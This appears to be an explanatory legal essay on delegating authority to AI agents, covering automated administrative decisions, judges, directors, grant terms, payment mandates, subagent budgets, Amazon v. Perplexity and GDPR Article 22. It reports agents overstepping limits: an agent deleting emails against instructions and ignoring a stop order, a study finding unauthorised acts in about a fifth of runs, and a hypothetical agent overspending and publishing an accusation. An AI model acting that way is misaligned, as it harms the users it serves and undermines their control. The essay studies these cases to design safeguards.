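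The conditions are so strict that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, found only a few practical examples, namely broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. The broadcasting rule, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also rules out full automation where a decision involves discretion. Tax offices follow a separate, looser code that lets them assess a return automatically unless a risk system flags it, an official picks it for a random check, or the taxpayer uses a special section of the form to ask for a person to handle it.

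Discretion is an imperfect measure of which decisions software can make. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that an official who decides whether a "prevailing public interest" exists has no discretion in the legal sense, because a court can fully review the answer, yet the question is very hard to program. An official may also have discretion on paper but only one lawful option in a particular case, and automating that decision may then be lawful.

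A breach usually makes the decision unlawful but not void, so the person who receives it still has to challenge it. Even then, the breach may be irrelevant, because German law treats it as a procedural error. If the decision required discretion, however, the breach is a substantive error and may make the decision void.

The latest reform, the Bundestag's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), was passed in May to cut red tape. It rewrote the Act's rules on electronic communication but left section 35a unchanged. There is pressure to loosen the section, though. The Bundesregierung's *Modernisierungsagenda* (2025), adopted by the federal cabinet in October 2025, includes a plan for a legal basis for fully automated decisions, which the industry association Bitkom welcomed. Bavaria has already dropped the bar on fully automating discretionary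 decisions from its own law, which requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings from a person.

### When nobody has made up their mind

An Australian taxpayer raised the opposite problem in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), where he tried to hold the state to a computer-generated letter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest that he had asked the tax office to waive. An official typed some details into a template, and the system sent a letter that the official had not read. It offered to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. Relying on the letter, he borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

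All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The official had not considered the waiver, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked authority to grant it, so there was no decision to communicate. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that the majority took this test from an earlier immigration case, in which the decision-maker had plainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his conclusion became final.

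Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the official was doing his ordinary job and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs the typist's faulty version without checking it has still made a decision, and Kerr thought this case was no different. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money in reliance on the letter.

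The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but thought that such a case was "unlikely to arise very often". That was a reasonable guess about template letters in 2018, but not about agents that write to thousands of people a day. Under the majority's test, an authority that automated such letters without a statute providing for it could disown its mistakes, and the recipients would bear the loss. Kerr's approach would not have bound the state to every error, because a court can still set aside an invalid decision. The tax office had chosen not to argue that this one was invalid. Parliament can also remove the problem, as it did for business names by providing that a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own.

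### Judging

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026) ("Guide to the application of agent technology in the judicial field") in May. Its first prohibition bars anyone from giving an agent the power to judge, approve or decide in any circumstances. A judge must expressly decide what evidence to accept, what happened, how the law applies and who wins. Agents can still serve documents and enter data.

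The guide also covers how judges might give up these powers unintentionally. A judge could order an agent to "generate the judgment" and skip the fact-finding and reasoning in between. The guide therefore requires systems to intercept such instructions, and an agent working through several steps must stop for human confirmation at every key one. It also prohibits "judgment suggestions" that could replace the judge's own decision. This is stricter than the rule in Illinois, where AI may propose a treatment plan, but it makes sense if judges who have seen a proposed answer find it hard to think of another.

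The document is guidance for judges, court staff and developers, and it sets no penalty for breaking the prohibition. It is based on the Chinese principle that whoever hears a case must decide it and answer for the result.

### Company office

Company law reserves the position of director for people more than it reserves particular decisions. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. If a company has none, the government can order it to appoint one, and ignoring the order is an offence. Software could not serve as one of the other directors either, because a director must at least be a legal person, which software is not.

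The harder question is how far human directors may rely on an agent that compares takeover bids or drafts the accounts. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on the advice of staff and carefully chosen experts. Those experts must be persons, so a board is probably safer if a qualified employee checks the agent's work and presents it. British directors must exercise independent judgment, so they cannot adopt an agent's output without examining it.

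In the Centro case of 2011, an Australian court applied a similar idea to reliance on people. The directors of a property group had relied on managers and auditors when they approved accounts that listed large short-term debts as long-term ones. The court held that they should have read the accounts and noticed the mistake themselves. That reasoning would not favour a director who had relied on software instead.

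### Personal acts

Some acts are so personal that even a trusted human representative cannot perform them. Under the German Civil Code, both partners must declare in person, and in each other's presence, that they want to marry. A court can annul a marriage that breaks this rule, though usually not once the couple have lived together as spouses for five years. The rules for wills are stricter, as only the testator can make one, and she may not let someone else choose who inherits. An agent can suggest the wording, but a German will made without a notary must be handwritten by the testator, so a printed draft with her signature is void.

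England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets others make many decisions for an adult who cannot make them, but it does not let anyone vote or consent to marriage or sexual relations on that person's behalf. A court can, however, make a will for such a person. English law therefore treats a will as slightly less personal than a marriage, probably because someone has to inherit the property anyway.

### Whether the reasons justify a ban

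Lawmakers usually want a person to answer for the decision. That aim alone supports naming someone responsible more than making that person decide. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline to its chatbot's answer without requiring that an employee had considered it. California's telephone number requirement adds some support for having a person decide, because a physician who has to explain a refusal to another doctor needs reasons of her own.

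Unlike software, a person can also lose a career over a decision. Regulators can withdraw a physician's licence, and a British court can disqualify an unfit director for up to 15 years. But the threat makes people careful only if they can change the result. A physician who signs refusals as fast as the software produces them risks discipline for decisions they don't control. The threat of discipline is therefore a good reason to reserve a decision for a professional only if they have the time and information to make it.

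The argument from discretion is that the legislature gave officials a choice so that they could respond to unforeseen facts. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German authorities mainly use deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed steps and settle every case in advance. An agent built on a language model can take unforeseen facts into account, so the technical part of this argument is getting weaker. But the legislature gave the power to an official, and banning automation until it decides otherwise respects that choice. The case for a ban is much weaker when the decision gives the applicant everything she asked for and affects nobody else.

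Dignity is the reason that least often justifies an absolute ban on automating a decision. Bremen's 1947 constitution places human beings above technology and machines, but an official cannot work out from that which letters to write personally. The argument is clearer for a will, whose value lies in being the testator's own choice. Even a program that predicted her wishes perfectly would not have made that choice. A defendant facing prison has a comparable claim to be heard by another human. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan mostly wants the scan, and a prompt review by a clinician would resolve most of her complaint.

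A right of review helps only the patients who use it. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses 200 requests out of 10,000. If one in ten of those patients asks for a review, and every review reverses the refusal, 180 wrong refusals remain. If a physician has to make every refusal, as California requires, and catches only half of the errors, 100 remain. In this example, California's rule leaves fewer wrong refusals than a right of review as long as physicians catch more than a tenth of the errors.

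### What reserving a decision can cost

None of these laws makes an exception for software that outperforms people. If an agent judged medical necessity better than physicians do, reserving the decision for physicians would lead to more mistakes. A ban on AI therapy may leave people who cannot find or afford a therapist with no help. The official aims of the Illinois ban, quoted in *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025), include protecting the jobs of the state's therapists. But *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (Silverboard and Santana, 2025) also links the almost unanimous vote to news reports of chatbots that had given inaccurate and sometimes harmful advice.

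Delay is another drawback of reserving decisions for people. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a German government bill of August 2026, describes migration offices that often cannot process applications within a reasonable time, but it would still leave each decision to staff. Software could compare a doubtful statement in an asylum application with public information online, but an official would have to assess the result manually. An Austrian government draft published by the Parliament would go further, allowing fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and "no-stop" procedures, which can grant a benefit without anyone having to apply.

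The Austrian benefits suggest that the best reply is to reserve for people only the part of a decision that can hurt the person concerned. Software can then grant requests quickly while people handle the refusals. Senator Becker, who wrote the California law, said in a California State Senate statement that AI should not have the "final say" on care, and his law prevents that without slowing approvals. However, software that approves too freely raises costs for everyone insured.

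Illinois did not draw such a line. Its ban covers both helpful and harmful conversations, so the objection about access is strongest there. The state could have allowed supervised AI sessions for people on waiting lists and measured the results. A defender of the ban can answer that a faulty chatbot may repeat the same mistake with thousands of clients, whereas a bad therapist harms only a few. That is a good reason to test such software before anyone relies on it, but not to keep the ban if the software passes. Test results would not change the rules on wills or marriage, because those rules do not exist to prevent mistakes.

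## Granting, limiting and proving the agent's authority

Ana may give her agent any decision that the law does not reserve for a person, but the agent has no authority until she grants it. A vague grant often works with human helpers, because they fill the gaps with common sense and can explain afterwards what they thought they were allowed to do. An agent can also produce an explanation, but nobody can be sure that it describes what happened inside the software. The user therefore has to set the terms beforehand, in a form that a shop, a bank or a court can check.

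### The terms of a grant

A complete grant covers who gives the authority, which acts it allows and up to what amount, whom the agent may deal with, how long the authority lasts, whether the agent may pass it on, how the user withdraws it, and how anyone can prove it.

Nobody can grant more authority than they hold. An office manager who may spend €500 without approval cannot give a purchasing agent a budget of €2,000. Companies can easily get this wrong, because the employee who installs an agent may have wide access to company systems but little authority to spend.

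The authorised acts should match what the agent's tools can do. "Deal with deliveries" could mean reading a tracking page or paying a customs charge, whereas "read", "order" and "pay" are each actions that a program can allow or block. A list of named sellers is easier to check than "reputable shops". A standing permission needs an end date, and authority for a single errand can end when the errand is done.

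A principal can withdraw a human agent's authority by telling her so, but telling a software agent may have no effect. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes what happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. The agent started deleting emails, apparently because her instruction was lost when the software condensed a very large inbox to fit the model's working memory. It continued after she told it to stop, and she "had to RUN" to her computer to end it.

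A user can reliably withdraw an agent's authority by a means the agent cannot ignore, such as cutting off its access to the mailbox or payment card. The user may also have to tell third parties that the authority has ended, because the agent's apparent authority can continue after its actual authority ends.

### Ana's grant as a record

The table shows what Ana allowed her agent to do without asking her again, next to what it did. Some terms, such as the dates, are additions a careful user would make.

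| Term | What Ana granted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants | Ana, for her own accounts and card | Used Ana's card |
| Acts | Compare prices, fill a basket, order, pay | Ordered and paid, then published an accusation |
| Goods | Household goods she has bought before | Bought a coffee machine |
| Amount per order | €100 | €1,400 |
| Amount per month | €300 | At least €1,400 |
| Sellers | Two named shops | A third shop |
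| Duration | 1 October to 31 December 2026 | Acted within these dates |
| Passing it on | Helper agents may compare prices but not buy | Used no helpers |
| Withdrawal | Ana cancels its access to her card and accounts | She had not done so |
| Proof | A signed copy, and a log the agent cannot edit | The log shows both acts |

The purchase broke the terms on goods, sellers and both amounts, and any one of these breaches would have put it outside Ana's permission. The accusation cost her nothing and involved no seller she had to approve, so only the list of acts excludes it. A grant that limited the money but not the acts would not have excluded the accusation, which caused the €3,000 loss.

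A written record would not have stopped either act. The agent had a saved card that worked in any shop, up to a limit far above €100. If Ana's bank had given her a separate card number with a €100 cap, the payment would have failed whatever the agent concluded about her wishes. Each term needs someone who can enforce it, usually the bank for terms about money. The record would still help Ana afterwards, but other rules also affect whether the contract binds her and who bears the cost of the payment.

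### Tokens, mandates and wallets

An access token is the usual way to give software limited access to an account. Ana logs in to the service herself and approves a request, and the service gives the agent a string of characters to use instead of her password. The service attaches a scope to the token, such as permission to read mail but not to send it. It can also set the token to expire after an hour, or cancel it early. Because the service checks the token each time the agent acts, the limit holds even if the model misreads its instructions.

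The service also decides which scopes exist. If a shop offers only one scope for placing orders, Ana cannot use it to set a limit of €100. If a shop offers agents no tokens, the agent may work in a browser where Ana is already logged in, and can then do almost anything she could do there.

Signed payment mandates handle amounts better. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. A mandate is a digital document that carries the user's cryptographic signature. Ana's device computes the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone later changes €20 to €200, the check fails.

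In the design Google announced, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for the exact goods and price. A user who wants the agent to buy later, in her absence, signs an "intent mandate" that sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The agent may complete only a purchase that meets those conditions. A "payment mandate" then shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

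The signature proves that the terms came from Ana's key and that nobody has altered them, but not that she understood them. If she signed an intent mandate for "whatever the kitchen needs", it would be authentic but would do little to rule out a coffee machine. The system also works only where shops and payment companies have adopted it.

In the EU, a public identity system could carry the same information. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that the revised EU rules on electronic identity (eIDAS 2) provide for a digital wallet. The wallet holds "attestations", which are electronic statements about a person that others can verify. An attestation might state that a particular agent may spend up to €100 on Ana's behalf until a certain date. No one in the EU may reject an attestation merely because it is electronic, and some kinds have the same legal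 effect as a paper document.

Rida is right that the wallet would add proof to ordinary agency law without replacing it. Ana can rely on her limit against an unlisted shop only if the shop reads it, as with Hacker and Holweg's traffic light. Certain businesses that must use strong customer identification, such as banks and telephone companies, have to accept the wallet, but a seller of coffee machines may not be one of them.

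Standards bodies are also working on the agent's identity, which is separate from its authority. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the Chinese standards released in June 2026 include identity codes for agents within a single management framework. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. An identity code would help the shop find out whose agent had bought the machine, but the shop would also need the grant to learn that Ana had allowed only €100.

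Blycha and colleagues propose joining the two through a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company, and through legal terms that software evaluates before each act. This would establish who is accountable for the permission, which tokens leave open. But it would require a great deal of new public infrastructure and would not cover unregistered agents. For a household, a card with a spending cap gives most of the protection against overspending with far less effort.

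### When agents pass authority to other agents

An agent may split a job among helpers, some of which another company may run. A human agent needs permission to appoint a subagent, and the same default makes sense for software. If the user permits it, the authority should shrink at every step, or at least never grow. A helper should be authorized to do only what its task requires, and its authority should cover no more sellers and end no later than that of the agent that created it.

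Budgets need particular care because software can copy a limit as easily as a file. Suppose Ana's agent has spent €120 of its €300 for the month and creates three helpers, each with a copy of her original terms. Each helper could then spend €300, or €900 between them, without breaking any limit it had received. The correct rule is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B* − *s*

where *B* is the agent's budget, *s* is what it has already spent, and each *b* is a helper's share. Here the three shares may come to no more than €180, and whatever the agent gives away it can no longer spend itself.

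Some token formats enforce part of this automatically. With macaroons, a format that researchers at Google published in 2014, anyone who holds a token can add a restriction before passing it on, but cannot remove an existing one. The agent could, for example, limit a helper's token to cleaning products. A shared budget still needs a common counter, because two helpers cannot see each other's spending. When Ana cancels the agent's access, its helpers must also lose theirs.

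Stefano Valente would go further and require explicit human approval each time an agent creates another agent. A reader of *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), his essay on what people should delegate to agents, feared that a second agent created on the first agent's own initiative would belong to nobody. Valente replied that the first agent "had no authorisation to create it". He argues that a new agent can do unlimited and irreversible damage because it inherits the user's authority but not her intentions.

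That argument holds for a helper with a full copy of the user's powers, but it is much less convincing for one that can only read price lists. An agent might create dozens of these in an hour, and Ana would learn nothing from approving them. Limiting the powers a helper can inherit deals with the danger more directly. Valente also suggests that users should know before they start whether an agent can create more agents on their behalf, which is easier to accept.

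### Why "handle my inbox" is weak evidence of consent

Valente also describes a user who tells an agent to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent sorts the messages and drafts replies, routine work that the user can undo. Then it judges one message urgent and sends a reply that commits her to a meeting, a payment or a public position. She authorised the agent in a sense, but somebody else would find it hard to show that she had agreed to that commitment.

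Agency law leads to a similar result because the agent's authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. A new secretary given the same instruction would probably file newsletters and confirm a dental appointment, but would ask before accepting a contract. The instruction supports the ordinary steps of the task, but supports a step less the more costly or unusual it is. However, the email's recipient sees only a message from the user's address.

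Two users may also read the same general instruction very differently. One may want every routine reply sent at once, while another would be horrified if anything went out under her name. To settle this before it begins, the agent can turn the instruction into a short list: it will sort and draft, ask before sending, and not accept any offer. Once the user confirms the list, it becomes a record of consent to particular acts.

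Valente's list of things that agents should never do, even with consent, goes too far. It includes "binding contractual commitments", which cover every order for detergent. Such a strict rule would stop Ana's shopping agent from buying the coffee machine, but also from buying anything else.

### How often agents leave their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents stay within what users ask of them when nothing technical prevents them from going further. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation. The tasks cover ten areas of life, including travel, shopping, finance and office work.

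Each task has an "authorization contract" that states the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the job, and the particular acts that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. This authorizes the agent to read the forum but not to post there through the user's account. In one run, the agent posted sensitive code there before it reported the correct fix. Ana's agent also went from reading a site to writing on it.

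The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could always finish the job without overstepping their authority, but no access control stopped them from overstepping it. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered what the limits were. The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model ran at a low and a high reasoning setting in each of three harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools. Running 286 tasks in each of these 24 combinations produced 6,864 runs.

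The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results. A human checked 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 97.

Skill at the task made no visible difference to how often agents exceeded their authority. Agents committed an unauthorised act in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the job, and more reasoning effort lowered the overall rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%. The software around the model, called the harness, sometimes mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a deployer cannot rely on a figure for the model alone.

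The researchers also compared matched pairs of tasks. In 87 pairs, one version contained a malicious instruction planted in the material, and the other contained an ordinary work pressure. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of the malicious versions and 23.5% of the ordinary ones. Defences against hackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. In another 91 pairs, the unauthorised act caused direct harm in one version but not in the other. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of the versions with direct harm and 20.8% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

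Only asking the user was associated with a clearly lower rate of overstepping. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs and overstepped in 14.0% of those, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and area of life. But they did not randomly assign agents to ask or stay silent, so the tasks in which agents asked may simply have had clearer limits. Even if asking caused the whole gap, agents that always asked would still overstep in about 14% of runs.

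Every task in the study came from a documented failure or a variation on one, so Zhang and colleagues read too much into the figure when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond her permission. An agent that reorders detergent will seldom face such situations. On the other hand, the judge counted only the unauthorised acts listed for each task, and the short tasks left less time for things to go wrong. The study gave agents only instructions and did not test tokens or capped cards, so it is most useful as evidence that instructions alone do not keep an agent within its limits.

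### The website's own permission

When Ana's agent enters a shop's website, it uses the shop's computer system, and the shop may not want it there. Ana's consent covers her account, her money and her data. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the main American case on the subject, concerns whether a user's consent also covers the shop's system.

American courts had faced an earlier version of the question in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. In 2008 it used its customers' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to send invitations to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal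 law against hacking, by continuing to access Facebook after receiving the letter.

The court accepted that Power could at first treat its customers' consent as permission. But it compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may refuse to let that person in, despite the friend's permission.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told the company before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon then blocked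 Comet by its digital fingerprint, and that Perplexity released an update that evaded the block.

Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October 2025 and sued four days later under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the federal claim requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon counted the hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet towards that loss.

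On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, the court relied on *Power Ventures* in reasoning that users' consent was not enough once Amazon had expressly forbidden access. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

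At the hearing, the judges asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered the computers, and said that much depended on finding the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the appeals court lifted the injunction because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win on either claim. The court based its reasoning on how the Assistant works. The software sends screenshots of the browser on the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, whereas Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

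The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and that word refers to a person or company. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals, so they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Some of the reasoning rests on a thin distinction. In both cases a company's software decided what to do in somebody else's account, against the website's express wishes. The court itself accepted that the result might differ if an agent made the same purchase from the provider's servers, without going through the user's computer. Ana would notice no difference between the two designs. The best defence of the distinction is that the CFAA is a criminal law about entering computers, so who entered is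 a natural question, and that a dispute about a shop's conditions belongs in another branch of law.

In the ruling, the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs), and they did not hold that a user's consent overrides a website's refusal. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) and asks where this leaves users, who may be breaking Amazon's terms if they are the ones accessing the site.

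On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the continuing case on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data on the company's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. New evidence about how the software communicates could matter a good deal, since the August ruling depended on that point.

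Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new personal assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice giving the reason, which was that using an unauthorised agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. The block let Amazon exclude an agent, at least for the moment, after it had failed to keep an injunction that did so.

### Whether a site should be able to refuse

A website has good reasons to want to know when it is being used by software rather than a person. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a customer will find it harder to spot a stolen account or settle a dispute over who placed an order. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. If that data leaked, customers might well blame Amazon. Meta responds to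 a similar criticism of Muse by saying that the agent can use passwords in secure storage without reading them.

Amazon also argues from ordinary commerce. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that delivery apps need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it, and that online travel agencies have the same relationship with airlines. A business that sells through an intermediary bears the consequences of the intermediary's mistakes. Amazon says, for example, that Comet did not offer customers the option of adding an item to a delivery already on its way, which can mean slower deliveries and more parcels. The appeals court found this kind of harm weak and abstract as a ground for an injunction, but a shop may have preferences about how it sells without proving irreparable harm.

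The case for users begins with the permission they already have. Ana may enter her own account, look at prices and buy. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permission as the user it acts for. Perplexity also called Amazon's legal threats bullying. On this view the agent is like a better browser, and a shop does not normally choose its customers' browsers. An agent may also help people who find websites difficult to use, and it can compare prices without being steered by the shop's recommendations.

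Amazon also has a commercial interest in the answer. Rida notes that it is experimenting with its own shopping assistants, so the dispute is partly about who controls access to customers. If every large shop could exclude outside agents, Ana might end up with one assistant per shop, each provided by the seller it was supposed to bargain with. The appeals court gave weight to this concern. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes its finding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

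Outside groups were similarly divided. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' association, filed a brief for Amazon, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed one for Perplexity together with Mozilla and others. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). One can agree with these groups about criminal law and still think a shop may set conditions.

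The two sides disagree less about whether agents should identify themselves than about whether shops may exclude them. An honest label on the agent would meet most of the security concerns and burden users very little. But a shop can use the same label to block the agent, which gives the agent's provider a reason to leave it off. A law that required agents to identify themselves would therefore work better if it also limited the grounds on which a dominant shop could block them. Goldman doubts that there is an easy answer. He points out that websites need legal protection against hostile traffic but tend to claim more protection than they need, and that people cannot check whether they have permission to visit every site they use.

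### The Doubao phone

The same conflict arose in China but did not lead to a judgment. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a trial phone on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps as a user would. Within days, users reported that the messaging app WeChat had logged them out, and some shopping and banking apps also resisted the assistant. ByteDance suspended the assistant's control of WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps, some games and schemes that pay users for activity.

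ByteDance argued that the phone's owner had to authorise the assistant, and that it handed sensitive steps such as payment back to her. Tencent, which runs WeChat, said that it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security measures. That is plausible, because software that operates a banking app on its own looks much the same whether the owner or a thief sent it. An app can therefore exclude a rival's agent without announcing a decision, which leaves the user with nothing to contest. Ji's view that the user's consent should be enough would have favoured ByteDance in court, but it could not have made WeChat work with the assistant.

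Ana cannot settle any of this herself, but when she names two shops in her grant, she can choose ones whose terms allow agents and have the agent identify itself there. Otherwise a shop may close her account over purchases she fully authorised.

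## Keeping a human final say that counts in law

However carefully Ana words her grant, the agent will face situations the grant does not cover, and she will want the final say on some that it does. China's Opinions promise users final authority over an agent's autonomous actions. "Final authority" could mean at least four different powers, and a user may hold one without the others.

### Four powers that often run together

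With prior approval, the agent cannot act until a person agrees. Interruption lets a person who is watching the agent work halt it partway through. Reversal undoes a completed act, and shutdown ends the agent's operation altogether.

Prior approval would have shown Ana the order for the €1,400 coffee machine before any money moved. To interrupt the order, she would have had to be watching during the few seconds between basket and payment. She can reverse the purchase only if the shop takes the machine back, and she cannot make people forget an accusation they have read. Shutting the agent down straight after the purchase would have prevented it from writing the accusation, but the €1,400 would already have left her account. Shutdown can also do harm, for example by leaving a traveller without a flight when the agent has cancelled one and not yet booked the replacement.

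In data protection law, the law firm Hogan Lovells makes a related distinction between human involvement, which is a person's part in making a decision, and human intervention, which someone can ask for after software has decided. A company that offers intervention has not, by doing so, involved a person in making the decision.

### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to the DPO Centre's *Article 22*, a company may fully automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies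 on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

Article 22 protects the person a decision is about. It doesn't help Ana challenge her own agent's purchase, because the purchase wasn't a decision about her. It could help her if the shop's software rejected her request to pay for the machine in instalments.

Companies often have a person somewhere in the process, so the meaning of "solely" matters. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

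In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's account that a poor score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They also worried about a gap in protection, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the score were only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to the applicant under Article 22, and the bank, which would have to, might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

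The ruling matters for any agent that makes recommendations and leaves final approval to a person. If an agent ranks job applicants and the employer rejects nearly everyone in the bottom half, the ranking may count as the decision, and the company that runs the agent may have to comply with Article 22 alongside the employer. The court set no percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous because it can mean either that the reviewer has stopped thinking or that the recommendations are good.

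### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

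The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how much the decision relies on profiling. It also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful. A future government could therefore accept a fairly weak check or rule one out.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, filled in much of the detail in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

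- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind it

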